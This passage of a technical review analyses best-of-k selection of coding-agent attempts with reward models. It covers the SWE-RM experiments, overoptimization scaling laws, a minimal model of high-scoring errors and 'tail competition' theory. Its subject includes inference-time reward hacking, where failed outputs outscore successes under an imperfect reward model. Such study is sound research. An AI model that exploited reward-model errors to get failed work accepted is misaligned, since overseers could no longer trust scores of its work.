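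Shum and colleagues attribute the falling curves to poor generalisation. They argue that an under-trained reward model is prone to misjudge out-of-distribution attempts, and that a larger k makes it more likely that the candidates include one. In their explanation, one failed attempt with a very high score is enough to make the selection wrong.

This explanation is plausible, but Shum and colleagues infer it from the shape of the curves. They did not identify which attempts were out of distribution or check whether the wrongly selected attempts were unlike the training data. A falling curve shows that failures are over-represented among the highest scores, since random scores would produce a flat line. However, a reward model that consistently gives high scores to some common kind of failure would also produce a falling curve, even if none of the attempts were unusual. Measuring how far each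 wrongly selected attempt lies from the training data would help distinguish the two explanations.

The experiment varied the amount of data, its variety and the length of training together, because smaller samples cover fewer tasks and projects and also lead to fewer weight updates. After only four updates, the model trained on 500 examples has probably changed little from the language model it started as. Its poor choices may therefore reflect the original model's judgement more than the narrowness of the training data.

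### Successes, failures and where they come from

The other experiments varied the mix of training data, and most of the resulting differences are only one or two points, which can easily be noise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that, across 60,000 attempts at the same benchmark, the success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run was counted.

Comparisons between reward models are less noisy because the models all choose from the same attempts, but some noise remains. Suppose two equally good reward models choose attempts with different outcomes on 40 of the 500 tasks. The difference between their totals then has a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3 tasks, which is 1.3 percentage points. Retraining a model with a different random seed would add more variation.

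Shum and colleagues first varied the ratio of successes to failures while keeping the total number of examples fixed.

| Successes : failures | AUC: Flash | AUC: Max | ECE: Flash | ECE: Max | Best@32: Flash | Best@32: Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.755 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.734 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.736 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
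| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

The paper recommends training on two successes for every failure. That ratio gave the best AUC and ECE for both policies, but the evidence that it improves selection is weak. For Max, the 1:4 ratio gave slightly better selection results, and Best@32 shows no clear trend across ratios for either policy. The practical argument is stronger because successes are scarce, and a 2:1 ratio uses all of them while requiring few failures.

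Much of the calibration pattern probably comes from base rates. In a 1:8 training set, 11% of attempts succeed, whereas Max succeeds 67% of the time. The difference is 0.56, close to the measured ECE of 0.541. The same subtraction gives 0.47 for the 1:4 ratio, 0.34 for 1:2, 0.17 for 1:1 and zero for 2:1, which roughly follows the measured values. A 2:1 ratio therefore suits a policy that solves about two thirds of its tasks, but not a much weaker one. Base rates don't affect how the attempts are ranked, which would explain why Best@32 barely changed with the ratio.

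Shum and colleagues also varied which policy produced the training data. For each of Flash and Max, they trained one reward model on the policy's own attempts (on-policy), one on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4 (off-policy), and one on a mixture. Best@32 for Flash was 58.6% with on-policy data, 58.2% with off-policy data and 59.6% with the mixture. For Max, the figures were 71.0%, 70.6% and 70.2%. The mixture had the highest AUC for both policies, by about 0.02, but the lowest best@32 for Max.

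Shum and colleagues conclude that mixing policies helps generalisation. The AUCs support this, but the selection results don't. Training on another policy's attempts alone lowered performance by only 0.4 points for each policy.

Pan and colleagues found a larger effect in a similar comparison. With eight attempts per task, training on a mixture of on-policy and off-policy data gave a success rate of about 27%, while training only on off-policy attempts by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet led to a plateau around 22%. On-policy data alone gave a moderate improvement. The policy was far weaker than those two models, so its failures may have looked quite different from theirs. The amount of data may also have contributed, because the off-policy set had about half as many successes as the on-policy set and a third as many as the mixture.

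The last of these comparisons varied the task collections.

| Training tasks | AUC: Flash | AUC: Max | ECE: Flash | ECE: Max | Best@32: Flash | Best@32: Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 0.814 | 0.774 | 0.076 | 0.048 | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| SWE-smith | 0.781 | 0.736 | 0.033 | 0.039 | 58.4% | 70.0% |
| SWE-Gym | 0.776 | 0.742 | 0.087 | 0.044 | 58.8% | 71.4% |
| SWE-Gym and SWE-smith | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 60.2% | 72.0% |
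| SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench | 0.802 | 0.762 | 0.087 | 0.039 | 61.0% | 71.2% |
| SWE-rebench and SWE-smith | 0.807 | 0.765 | 0.138 | 0.107 | 59.6% | 71.4% |
| All three | 0.807 | 0.766 | 0.067 | 0.033 | 61.2% | 71.8% |

SWE-rebench was the best single collection, and its lead of more than two points for Flash is among the larger differences in these experiments. The final recipe adds SWE-smith and SWE-Gym, mainly to improve calibration. Adding both lowered the ECE slightly, but adding SWE-smith alone raised it considerably. For both policies, the three collections together had the same Best@32 as SWE-rebench alone. The better reason for combining them is that they supply more examples.

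### Attempts too long to score

The length of the reward model's context window had a much clearer effect. An attempt that exceeds the window gets no valid score, so a correct but long solution is excluded from the selection. Shum and colleagues measured this with attempts by Max.

| Context window (tokens) | Attempts that fit | Best@32 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
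| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

Almost no attempts fit in the smallest window, so the result is close to Max's pass@1 of 67.0%, as expected from a random choice. A window of 32,000 tokens, the usual size in earlier work on coding agents, fits four of the 32 attempts on average. Fewer tend to fit for difficult tasks, where attempts are usually longer.

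The gains aren't closely proportional to the share of attempts that fit. Going from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens made room for an additional 75% of all attempts and added 3.2 points, while going from 64,000 to 256,000 made room for another 12% and added 3.8. Long attempts may be concentrated on tasks where a good choice matters most. But in the last step, only about 80 more attempts out of 16,000 fit and seven more tasks were solved, so some of that gain is probably noise.

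Shum and colleagues report that the model with a 256,000-token context window needs only about twice the memory of one with a 32,000-token window and takes about as long to give a score, because it has to produce just one token.

### Older reward models on newer agents

Shum and colleagues also compared SWE-RM with four existing selectors. Agentless generates tests that reproduce the reported bug and ranks patches by how many of those tests they pass. DeepSWE has two selectors, one based on tests and the other a reward model. The fourth is Pan and colleagues' reward model, trained on 2,636 examples from SWE-Gym. The table adds a third policy, OpenHands-LM-32B, whose attempts were not in SWE-RM's training data.

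| Best-of-32 selector | OpenHands-LM-32B | Flash | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pass@1) | 37.2% | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless, tests | 42.4% | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE, tests | 44.2% | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| SWE-Gym reward model | 41.6% | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE reward model | 44.6% | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | 48.8% | 62.0% | 74.6% |

For Max, the SWE-Gym reward model chose from 32 attempts per task and did worse than a random pick, solving eight fewer tasks (1.6 points) than an average single run. Agentless and the DeepSWE reward model also scored below pass@1. But picking an attempt at random for each task is equivalent to one more run, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points between runs. The 1.6-point shortfall is therefore good evidence that the SWE-Gym model did not help with Max, but weak evidence that it did harm.

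The SWE-Gym model had a small training set, but it also had a context window of only 32,000 tokens. When Shum and colleagues limited their own kind of reward model to that length, it reached only 67.4%. The shorter window can therefore account for about 7 of the 9.2 points between the SWE-Gym model and SWE-RM, leaving about 2 points for differences in training data, base model and everything else.

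The DeepSWE reward model is a better comparison, because its 76,000-token window holds nearly all of Max's attempts. It reached 66.2%, while Shum and colleagues' SWE-RM reached 70.6% with only 64,000 tokens, so context length can't explain the gap. Training data probably explains part of it, since DeepSWE's came from 10 projects and SWE-RM's from about 170, but the number of DeepSWE examples is not public.

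SWE-RM also had an advantage with Flash and Max because it had trained on attempts by both. It beat the DeepSWE reward model by more than 8 points for each of them, but by 4.2 points for OpenHands-LM-32B. The comparison of on-policy and off-policy data suggests that training on a model's own attempts helps only slightly, so the difference in leads may have other causes.

Two later papers report tests of the SWE-Gym reward model on other coding agents. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) describes three agents of different sizes, each making 32 attempts per task. *SWE-World* (2026) describes one agent, SWT-32B, making eight attempts per task. The table combines these results with those of Shum and colleagues, in order of pass@1.

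| Policy | Attempts | Pass@1 | With SWE-Gym reward model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands-LM-32B | 32 | 37.2% | 41.6% | +4.4 |
| SWE-Hero-7B | 32 | 50.0% | 52.9% | +2.9 |
| Flash | 32 | 51.6% | 51.2% | −0.4 |
| SWT-32B | 8 | 55.0% | 59.6% | +4.6 |
| SWE-Hero-14B | 32 | 57.4% | 62.0% | +4.6 |
| SWE-Hero-32B | 32 | 60.1% | 63.8% | +3.7 |
| Max | 32 | 67.0% | 65.4% | −1.6 |

The reward model helped five of the seven policies, so selection can help even when the reward model is trained on fewer than 5,000 examples. A reward model from the R2E-Gym project, trained on 3,321 examples, likewise raised the scores of the three SWE-Hero agents by 3.7 to 5.9 points. Each figure covers only one value of k, so Best@k could have peaked at a smaller k and then declined while staying above pass@1.

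Policy strength doesn't explain the two exceptions either, since Flash has about the same pass@1 as SWE-Hero-7B. Few of Max's attempts fit into the reward model's window, and the same may be true of Flash, which belongs to the same model family. Flash's and Max's attempts may also have been less similar to the SWE-Gym model's training data, most of which came from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder. The SWE-Hero agents are also fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. The published results can't separate these two explanations.

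### Whether AUC and calibration predict selection

The SWE-Gym model's AUC was almost as high as SWE-RM's, but their Best@32 scores differed much more. For the Max policy, the AUCs were 0.752 and 0.768, and Best@32 differed by 9.2 points. For the Flash policy, the AUCs were 0.776 and 0.783, and Best@32 differed by 10.8 points. The DeepSWE reward model had a lower AUC than the SWE-Gym model for both policies but selected better trajectories.

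One reason is that a reward model can get a high pooled AUC by recognising easy tasks. Suppose a policy always solves 60% of the tasks, never solves 26%, and solves the remaining 14% half the time, for a pass@1 of 67%. A reward model that scored every attempt by the success rate of its task would have an AUC of 0.99, but it would choose randomly among attempts at the same task because they would all have the same score.

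Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured a similar effect for chat replies. GPT-5 scored four replies to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall but only 0.27 within prompts, and picking the highest-scored reply captured 21% of the possible gain over a random choice. About three quarters of the variation in GPT-5's scores was between prompts. Ties were part of the problem, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and two thirds of the comparisons were tied. Scores based on the probabilities of YES and NO largely avoid ties, but they don't fix the weak correlation within prompts.

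We would still learn little about the top of the ranking from an AUC computed within tasks. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that the accuracy of best-of-k selection at large k depends on how well the scores separate successes from failures at the highest thresholds.

The SWE-Gym model's context window may also distort the comparison. Most attempts were too long for the model to score, and Shum and colleagues don't state how they handled these when computing its AUC. If they left them out, the AUC of 0.752 covers only the shortest attempts.

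AUC predicts Best@32 better when the reward models have similar designs. Across the seven models in the comparison of task collections, the correlation between the two is about 0.8 for each policy. AUC is still only a rough guide. For Flash, the finished SWE-RM had a lower AUC than the model trained on SWE-rebench alone (0.783 against 0.814) but was slightly better at selecting trajectories.

In the experiments on training data, lower ECE did not reliably mean better selection. For Flash, the model trained on SWE-smith had the lowest ECE of the seven and the worst selection. For Max, the model trained at a 1:4 ratio had more than twice the ECE of the one trained at 2:1 but selected slightly better. In the comparison of existing reward models, the order by ECE matches the order by Best@32 for all three policies, probably because the best-trained model was better on both measures.

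Shum and colleagues measured AUC and ECE mainly because of reinforcement learning, in which the policy trains on the reward model's scores. They compared two reward models, A and B, each trained on 20,000 examples. Selection with A raised the success rate by 4.7 points, and selection with B raised it by 4.5. A had an AUC of 0.764 and an ECE of 0.077, while B had an AUC of 0.669 and an ECE of 0.210. When each served as the reward in reinforcement learning, the policy improved smoothly with A, but training with B became unstable and collapsed.

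The difference arises because selection uses only the highest score, while reinforcement learning uses all of them. The policy attempts each problem several times, and training makes the actions in each attempt more or less likely according to its score. It is less clear whether the problem was B's ranking or its calibration. Wrong ranking of attempts at the same problem is more likely, because Shum and colleagues' training method subtracts the average reward for a problem and divides by the spread, so scores that are uniformly too high or too low would do no harm. The training data for A and B also differed in the ratio of successes to failures, the policies and the task collections, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these made B unsuitable.

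Reinforcement learning did benefit from a good reward model. A policy trained on both test results and SWE-RM's scores solved 54.8% of the tasks in a single attempt, compared with 51.8% for one trained on test results alone. But best-of-k results are a poor way to choose a reward model for reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-k selection, yet can be worse for reinforcement learning than a less accurate one.

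## Why more candidates raise the chance of a wrong choice

Shum and colleagues attribute their falling curves to the growing chance, as candidates are added, that a failed attempt will get a very high score. Researchers had already proposed this explanation for single answers from language models. Single answers take little compute to produce, so experiments can use thousands of candidates per question and follow the curve much further.

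### Falling curves for single answers

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school maths problems. A 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a solution counted as a success if its final answer was correct. They trained a reward model of the same size to predict success. On new problems, the success rate of the solution the reward model scored highest rose until k reached about 400 and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search eventually finds too many solutions that fool the reward model.

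In one published example of such an error, the problem asks for the total weight of a student's books. The solution that the reward model ranked highest leaves out the maths and science books, so it gives 13 pounds instead of 17. It adds up the French, English and history books correctly, so a reader can find the error only by comparing the solution with the question.

A vote among the highest-scored solutions did better than taking the top one. Voting worked best among the top 3 to 5 of 100 candidates, and among about the top 30 of 3,200. A single wrong solution with a high score loses such a vote unless other candidates repeat its error. Coding agents can't use the method directly, because two correct patches rarely match line for line.

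*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the decline more precisely by replacing human judges with a large "gold" reward model. The researchers used the gold model to compare pairs of chat answers and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then selected answers with a small model and checked the gold scores of those answers.

They measured the strength of selection by the KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from that of ordinary answers. For best-of-k selection it is ln k − (k − 1)/k. With d as its square root, the average gain in gold score was

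R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to k = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to k = 60,000.

The decline is slow because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of k. If the gain peaked at k = 148, where the KL divergence is 4, it would disappear at a KL divergence of 16, which takes about 24 million candidates.

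More training data raised the gold scores and reduced the decline. Shum and colleagues' experiment couldn't separate the effect of more data from that of more weight updates, because their larger training sets also meant more updates. When Gao and colleagues trained for four passes over the same data instead of one, the gold score didn't change, but one pass over four times as much data did substantially better. At least for these small chat reward models, the improvement came from the additional data rather than the additional updates.

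Gao and colleagues also explain why ordinary noise can't account for the fall. Suppose a score is the true quality of an answer plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with equal variance. An answer that scores two points above average is then expected to be one point better than average. The expected gain in quality is only half the gain in score, but a higher score always means a better answer on average. For the curve to turn down, the errors must depend on the answer, with bad answers receiving the largest overestimates. Gao and colleagues expect most of the decline to come from answers outside the reward model's training distribution, though they did not test this directly.

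Later work also varies the amount of training data and shows that other curves are possible. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M) and selected from up to 8,192 answers (k). The largest gain at any k grew roughly in line with √(ln M), so the returns from more data diminished sharply. By that formula, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the largest gain by about 40%.

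The theory gives a simple reason for the limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so a reward model with no information about any other answer could at best identify the best of those 2M. Stronger selection would then add nothing. Real reward models generalise to answers outside their training data, so this argument explains the shape of the relationship better than its size.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which selecting too hard on an imperfect score must lower true quality. Those conditions don't always hold. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a reward model that adds the same constant to every true score. It ranks candidates perfectly even though every score is wrong, so more candidates can only help.

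### A minimal model

A two-parameter model can show the chance of selecting a successful attempt rising and then falling as candidates are added. Each attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability q, it is a high-scoring error, which the reward model scores above every success. All other attempts are ordinary failures, which the reward model scores below every success.

The selected attempt succeeds if the k attempts include no high-scoring error and at least one success. The chance of no high-scoring error is (1 − q)^k. This includes the cases in which every attempt is an ordinary failure, which have probability (1 − p − q)^k. Subtracting them gives

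Best@k = (1 − q)^k − (1 − p − q)^k.

The table uses p = 0.30 and q = 0.02. The middle three columns cover every possible outcome, and the last gives the ceiling.

| k | Success selected (Best@k) | Only ordinary failures | At least one high-scoring error | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 68.0% | 2.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 49.8% | 46.2% | 4.0% | 51.0% |
| 4 | 70.9% | 21.4% | 7.8% | 76.0% |
| 8 | 80.5% | 4.6% | 14.9% | 94.2% |
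| 16 | 72.2% | 0.2% | 27.6% | 99.7% |
| 32 | 52.4% | 0.0% | 47.6% | 100.0% |

Best@k peaks at k = 8. By k = 32, nearly half the tasks have a high-scoring error among their candidates, although almost every task also has a successful one. From k = 60 onwards, selection does worse than a single attempt.

Yet this reward model orders 97% of success–failure pairs correctly, since only 2 of every 70 failures outrank the successes.

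Best@k rises and then falls because each new attempt can either rescue a task or ruin it. The new attempt rescues a task if it succeeds and all k earlier attempts were ordinary failures, which has probability p(1 − p − q)^k. It ruins a task if the current pick is a success and the new attempt is a high-scoring error, which has probability q × Best@k. Going from one attempt to two rescues 20.4% of tasks and ruins 0.6%, while going from eight to nine rescues 1.4% and ruins 1.6%. The number of tasks left to rescue falls quickly as k grows, but the number that an error could ruin stays high.

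The next table gives the k with the highest Best@k for other values of p and q, and the success rate there.

| | q = 0.001 | q = 0.02 | q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.10 | k = 44 (94.8%) | k = 17 (59.6%) | k = 10 (40.2%) |
| p = 0.30 | k = 16 (98.1%) | k = 8 (80.5%) | k = 6 (66.0%) |
| p = 0.60 | k = 7 (99.1%) | k = 4 (90.2%) | k = 3 (81.5%) |

A better policy peaks at a smaller k because it needs fewer attempts to produce a success. A better reward model moves the peak to a slightly larger k. At p = 0.30, cutting the error rate q by a factor of 20, from 0.02 to 0.001, only doubles the best k from 8 to 16. The better reward model helps more by raising the peak and making the decline after it more gradual. With q = 0.001, Best@k drops from 98.1% at k = 16 to 96.8% at k = 32, a loss that could easily go undetected on a benchmark of 500 tasks.

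If the reward model made the opposite mistake and scored a tenth of the successes below every failure, the curve would climb roughly as if p were 0.27 and would still approach 100%.

### Averaging over different tasks

A benchmark curve averages over tasks, and p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, varies widely among them. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an example from the MATH benchmark, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would succeed on 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because 44 of the 128 problems are ones the model almost never solves. Coding tasks also vary. Of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 26 were not solved by any of the 175 agents whose results Iyengar examined.

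The table applies the minimal model to mixtures of tasks. Every column has an average p of 0.30 and an average q of 0.02. In the mixed benchmark, half the tasks are easy (p = 0.55) and half are hard (p = 0.05). In the last column, p is the same for every task, but all high-scoring errors occur on a tenth of the tasks, where q is 0.20.

| k | Identical tasks | Easy half | Hard half | Mixed average | Errors on 10% of tasks |
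|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 55.0% | 5.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 4 | 70.9% | 88.8% | 17.4% | 53.1% | 71.9% |
| 8 | 80.5% | 85.0% | 29.1% | 57.0% | 86.5% |
| 16 | 72.2% | 72.4% | 41.1% | 56.7% | 90.0% |
| 32 | 52.4% | 52.4% | 42.6% | 47.5% | 90.0% |

Mixing easy and hard tasks lowers the peak and flattens the curve. Between k = 8 and k = 16, the average hardly moves, but the easy tasks lose almost 13 points and the hard ones gain 12. A flat average can therefore hide losses that the reward model is already causing on tasks the policy usually solves. The best k is 5 for the easy half and 24 for the hard half, which suggests using fewer attempts on easy tasks.

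Selection accuracy collapses as candidates are added if high-scoring errors can occur on any task, but it hardly falls if the same average rate of errors is concentrated on a few tasks. Selection soon fails on nearly all of the affected tasks, while accuracy on the rest approaches 100%, so overall accuracy rises to a plateau at 90%.

### The best success against the best failure

The minimal model assumes that some failures always outrank every success. Real scores vary more gradually, and *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes this general case. Among k attempts at a task, about pk succeed and (1 − p)k fail. Selection works if the highest-scoring success outscores the highest-scoring failure. As k grows, both maximum scores rise, and the outcome increasingly depends on the upper tails of the two score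 distributions.

The start of the curve depends on something else. Let a be the chance that a random success outscores a random failure on the same task. Two attempts consist of one success and one failure with probability 2p(1 − p), and selection then picks the success with probability a. The change from one attempt to two is therefore

Best@2 − Best@1 = p(1 − p)(2a − 1).

The curve rises at first when a is above one half. The two possible starts and the two possible outcomes at very large k combine to give four phases.

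| A random success usually outscores a random failure | Side with the top score at very large k | Best@k as k grows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Successes | Rises towards 100% |
| No | Successes | Falls at first, then recovers |
| Yes | Failures | Rises, then falls towards 0% |
| No | Failures | Falls towards 0% |

Yano and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" for the pattern of a rise followed by a fall. The curve can also settle at a middle value, but with normal distributions this happens only if successes and failures have exactly the same distribution of scores.

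Suppose that the scores of successes follow a normal distribution with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of failures one with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. Then the curve rises and later falls if

μ_c > μ_w and σ_w > σ_c.

Successful attempts have a higher mean score, so they win most comparisons between two attempts, but the scores of failed attempts are more spread out, so the very highest scores belong to failures. Noise that was independent of whether an attempt had succeeded couldn't produce this error, because it would give both groups the same spread.

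The highest of k values from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 ln k) standard deviations above the mean. Setting the two maximum scores equal gives the approximate crossover

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ),

where n is the number of attempts. Because of the exponential, small changes in the scores move n* a long way. With a mean gap of 2 and σ_c = 1, a failure spread of 2 gives n* = e², or about 7. A spread of 1.5 gives n* = e⁸, or about 2,980.

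Calculating Best@k exactly for these two cases, with a policy that succeeds half the time, gives the following curves.

| k | Failure spread 2 (n* ≈ 7) | Failure spread 1.5 (n* ≈ 2,980) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66% | 68% |
| 8 | 72% | 85% |
| 32 | 59% | 87% |
| 128 | 38% | 85% |

With the larger spread, the curve peaks at k = 5, close to n*. With the smaller spread, it peaks at about k = 24, far below n*, and then declines slowly, to 72% at k = 2,980. Yano and colleagues found that n* matched the best k well in their simulations, but they describe it as a rough scale for the crossover, not the exact optimum. It indicates whether the danger lies at tens of attempts or at thousands, but is a poor guide to where the gains stop.

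Even when the failure rate under a reward model approaches zero as k grows, it falls more slowly than under an oracle selector. An oracle fails only if all k attempts fail, which has probability (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.30, about 6.5 further attempts cut that probability by a factor of ten. With a reward model, more attempts also tend to raise the highest score among the failures, which a success must beat to be selected. For normally distributed scores, the failure rate then shrinks as a power of k instead of exponentially. If successes and failures have the same mean score but successes have a 20% larger spread, the failure rate falls as k^−0.44, apart from slowly changing factors, so cutting it by a factor of ten takes nearly 190 times as many attempts. A success rate that rises slowly with k and stays well below Pass@k is therefore not evidence that it will later fall.

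### Scores from real reward models

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on 2,878 pairs of a language model and a mathematics or competitive programming problem. Six reward models scored 10,000 answers for each pair. The researchers then simulated selection by drawing k answers from these pools 1,000 times.

Successes had a higher mean score than failures in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, failures also had the larger spread of scores, a combination that should eventually make selection worse as k grows. Yet selection across all cases kept improving up to k = 8,192. The table gives success rates for four of the reward models, for all cases and for those that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking.

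| Reward model | All cases: k = 32 | All cases: k = 8,192 | Hacking cases: k = 32 | Hacking cases: k = 1,024 | Hacking cases: k = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 15.1% | 3.7% |
| Skywork, 4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 25.6% | 17.9% |
| Skywork, 8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 15.3% | 4.9% |
| Allen AI, 8B | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 16.4% | 5.7% |

The condition for a fall concerns very large k, and in many cases the crossover, n*, probably lies beyond 8,192. Based on average GSM8K scores, n* is about 22 for RAMO, a reward model with which falls were especially common, and well over a billion for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model based on Llama.

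The last column shows large falls, but their direction is expected because these are the cases with the falling pattern. At k = 8,192, most simulated draws include the highest-scored answer in the pool of 10,000, so the result for each problem depends largely on whether that answer is right. A fresh pool might have a different top answer. The figures for smaller k are more reliable, and they show little change in the hacking cases, where most of the loss came after k = 1,024.

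The assumption of normal distributions is also rough. For one model's answers to MATH problems, RAMO's scores for correct answers passed a normality test on 47% of the problems, but its scores for incorrect answers passed on fewer than 5%. Skewed distributions fitted better. The rule about means and spreads and the formula for n* both depend on the normal distribution, but the idea of competing maximum scores doesn't.

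Yano and colleagues use the same quantities to decide when to stop sampling, so they have to estimate the two distributions without knowing which answers are correct.

### Applying the theory to agents

Both the minimal model and the theory of competing maximum scores treat attempts at a task as independent. This is usually accurate for agents, since one run doesn't influence the next if each starts from the same prompt and a fresh copy of the environment. Attempts are not independent if they branch from a shared beginning, as in Xia and colleagues' tree search, or if one changes a live website that another then visits.

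Attempts at the same task still resemble each other because they face the same difficulties. If an issue is ambiguous, an agent may misread it in the same way on most attempts and produce the same plausible but wrong patch. q therefore differs between tasks, though this doesn't violate independence. Suppose that on one task 10% of attempts succeed and 60% make the same convincing mistake. Best@k then falls from 10% at k = 1 to 7% at k = 2. If only a few tasks are like this, the benchmark curve levels off, as in the example with errors on a tenth of the tasks.

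Some evidence suggests that how convincing an error is depends on the particular answer and task. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH problems, each assessed by eight language model judges, and found that at least six judges had marked the answer correct in a third of cases. For coding agents, Iyengar used 22 attempts at each of 492 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, scored by a reward model that reads the patch. A task's average score correlated with its success rate at 0.59, and the reward model's AUC was 0.79 across all attempts but 0.75 within tasks. Calculations with the theory therefore have to treat each task separately and then average the results.

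Many reward models for agents give scores between 0 and 1, while a normal distribution has no upper limit. For the YES/NO score r, the theory can instead use the difference between the two log-probabilities, l_y − l_n, which has no upper limit. Because r rises with this difference, ranking by either quantity selects the same attempt.

Ties for the top score matter, for instance if rounding turns many high scores into exactly 1. Iyengar derives an exact formula for scores that fall into a limited number of levels, with random choice among ties. The minimal model is the three-level case, with high-scoring errors at the top, successes in the middle and ordinary failures at the bottom. At large k, Best@k approaches the share of successes among attempts at the top level. That share is zero in the minimal model, so Best@k falls to zero.

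A few successes at the top score are enough to prevent the collapse. Take p = 0.30 and q = 0.02 again, but let some of the successes, amounting to 8% of all attempts, tie with the high-scoring errors. Best@k then reaches 84.9% at k = 10 and declines only to 80% as k grows, because four out of five attempts at the top score are successes. The rate of high-scoring errors is the same as before, so how much they harm selection also depends on how many successes tie with them.

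A stronger policy might produce failures that are harder to recognise, so more of them would score highly. Iyengar's tests on mathematics give this only limited support. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed a fixed score threshold more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter version. But the larger model's correct answers scored higher too, and a uniform shift in a policy's scores doesn't affect best-of-k selection. When Iyengar adjusted the thresholds so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19 reward models. Gao and colleagues also found that gold scores peaked at almost the same k for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Neither experiment involved long trajectories, where a stronger agent may fail in different ways.

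The number of attempts is the biggest difference between agents and the experiments on single answers. Coding experiments rarely go beyond 32 attempts per task, and at 32 even Yano and colleagues' hacking cases had barely begun to decline. If the curves for agents decline within 32 attempts, high-scoring errors must be fairly common, closer to 2% of attempts than to 0.1%.

It is also hard to predict the curve from a small sample of attempts. Iyengar estimated the score distributions from two, four or six attempts per coding task and used the exact formula to predict selection with up to 16. The predictions were off by 3.3 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for a power law fitted directly to the early part of the curve. A handful of attempts probably contains too few of the very high scores that the formula depends on. The power law can't turn downwards, so its small error suggests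 that the curve did not fall steeply within 16 attempts with this particular reward model.

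## Best-of-k curves measured on coding agents

Agent experiments usually cover 32 attempts or fewer. Over that range, most published best-of-k curves rise but stay well below Pass@k. Some level off early, and a few fall.

### A dip in 2024 and a steady rise in 2025

Researchers at the cloud company Nebius have published both an uneven curve and a rising one. *Leveraging training and search for better software engineering agents* (2024) describes a critic trained on about 21,000 attempts, 8,300 of them successful. The critic chose among attempts by a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B at 50 tasks randomly sampled from SWE-bench Verified.

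Using the critic to select among k attempts succeeded more often than making a single attempt, but the success rate did not rise steadily with k. Nebius attributed this to occasional out-of-distribution attempts that the critic scored too highly. Shum and colleagues later gave the same explanation for their own falling curves.

The curve did rise steadily when the attempts came from guided search, in which the critic also picks the agent's action at every turn. With ten attempts per task, the selected attempt succeeded 48% of the time. The group suggested that guided search produces fewer out-of-distribution attempts, but did not report how far out of distribution any of the attempts were.

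Zainullina and colleagues, largely the same team, repeated the experiment in 2025 with a new critic, again on 50 tasks. In both studies, the agent started again if an attempt ended without a submission. The table shows the 2025 results.

| Candidates | Average attempt | Best@5 | Best@10 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-based agent, ordinary attempts | 22.8% | 32.3% | 37.6% | 41.8% |
| Qwen-based agent, guided search | 32.4% | 40.0% | 44.1% | 51.2% |
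| GPT-4o, ordinary attempts | 22.0% | 34.0% | not tested | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o, guided search | 29.2% | 40.0% | not tested | 48.0% |

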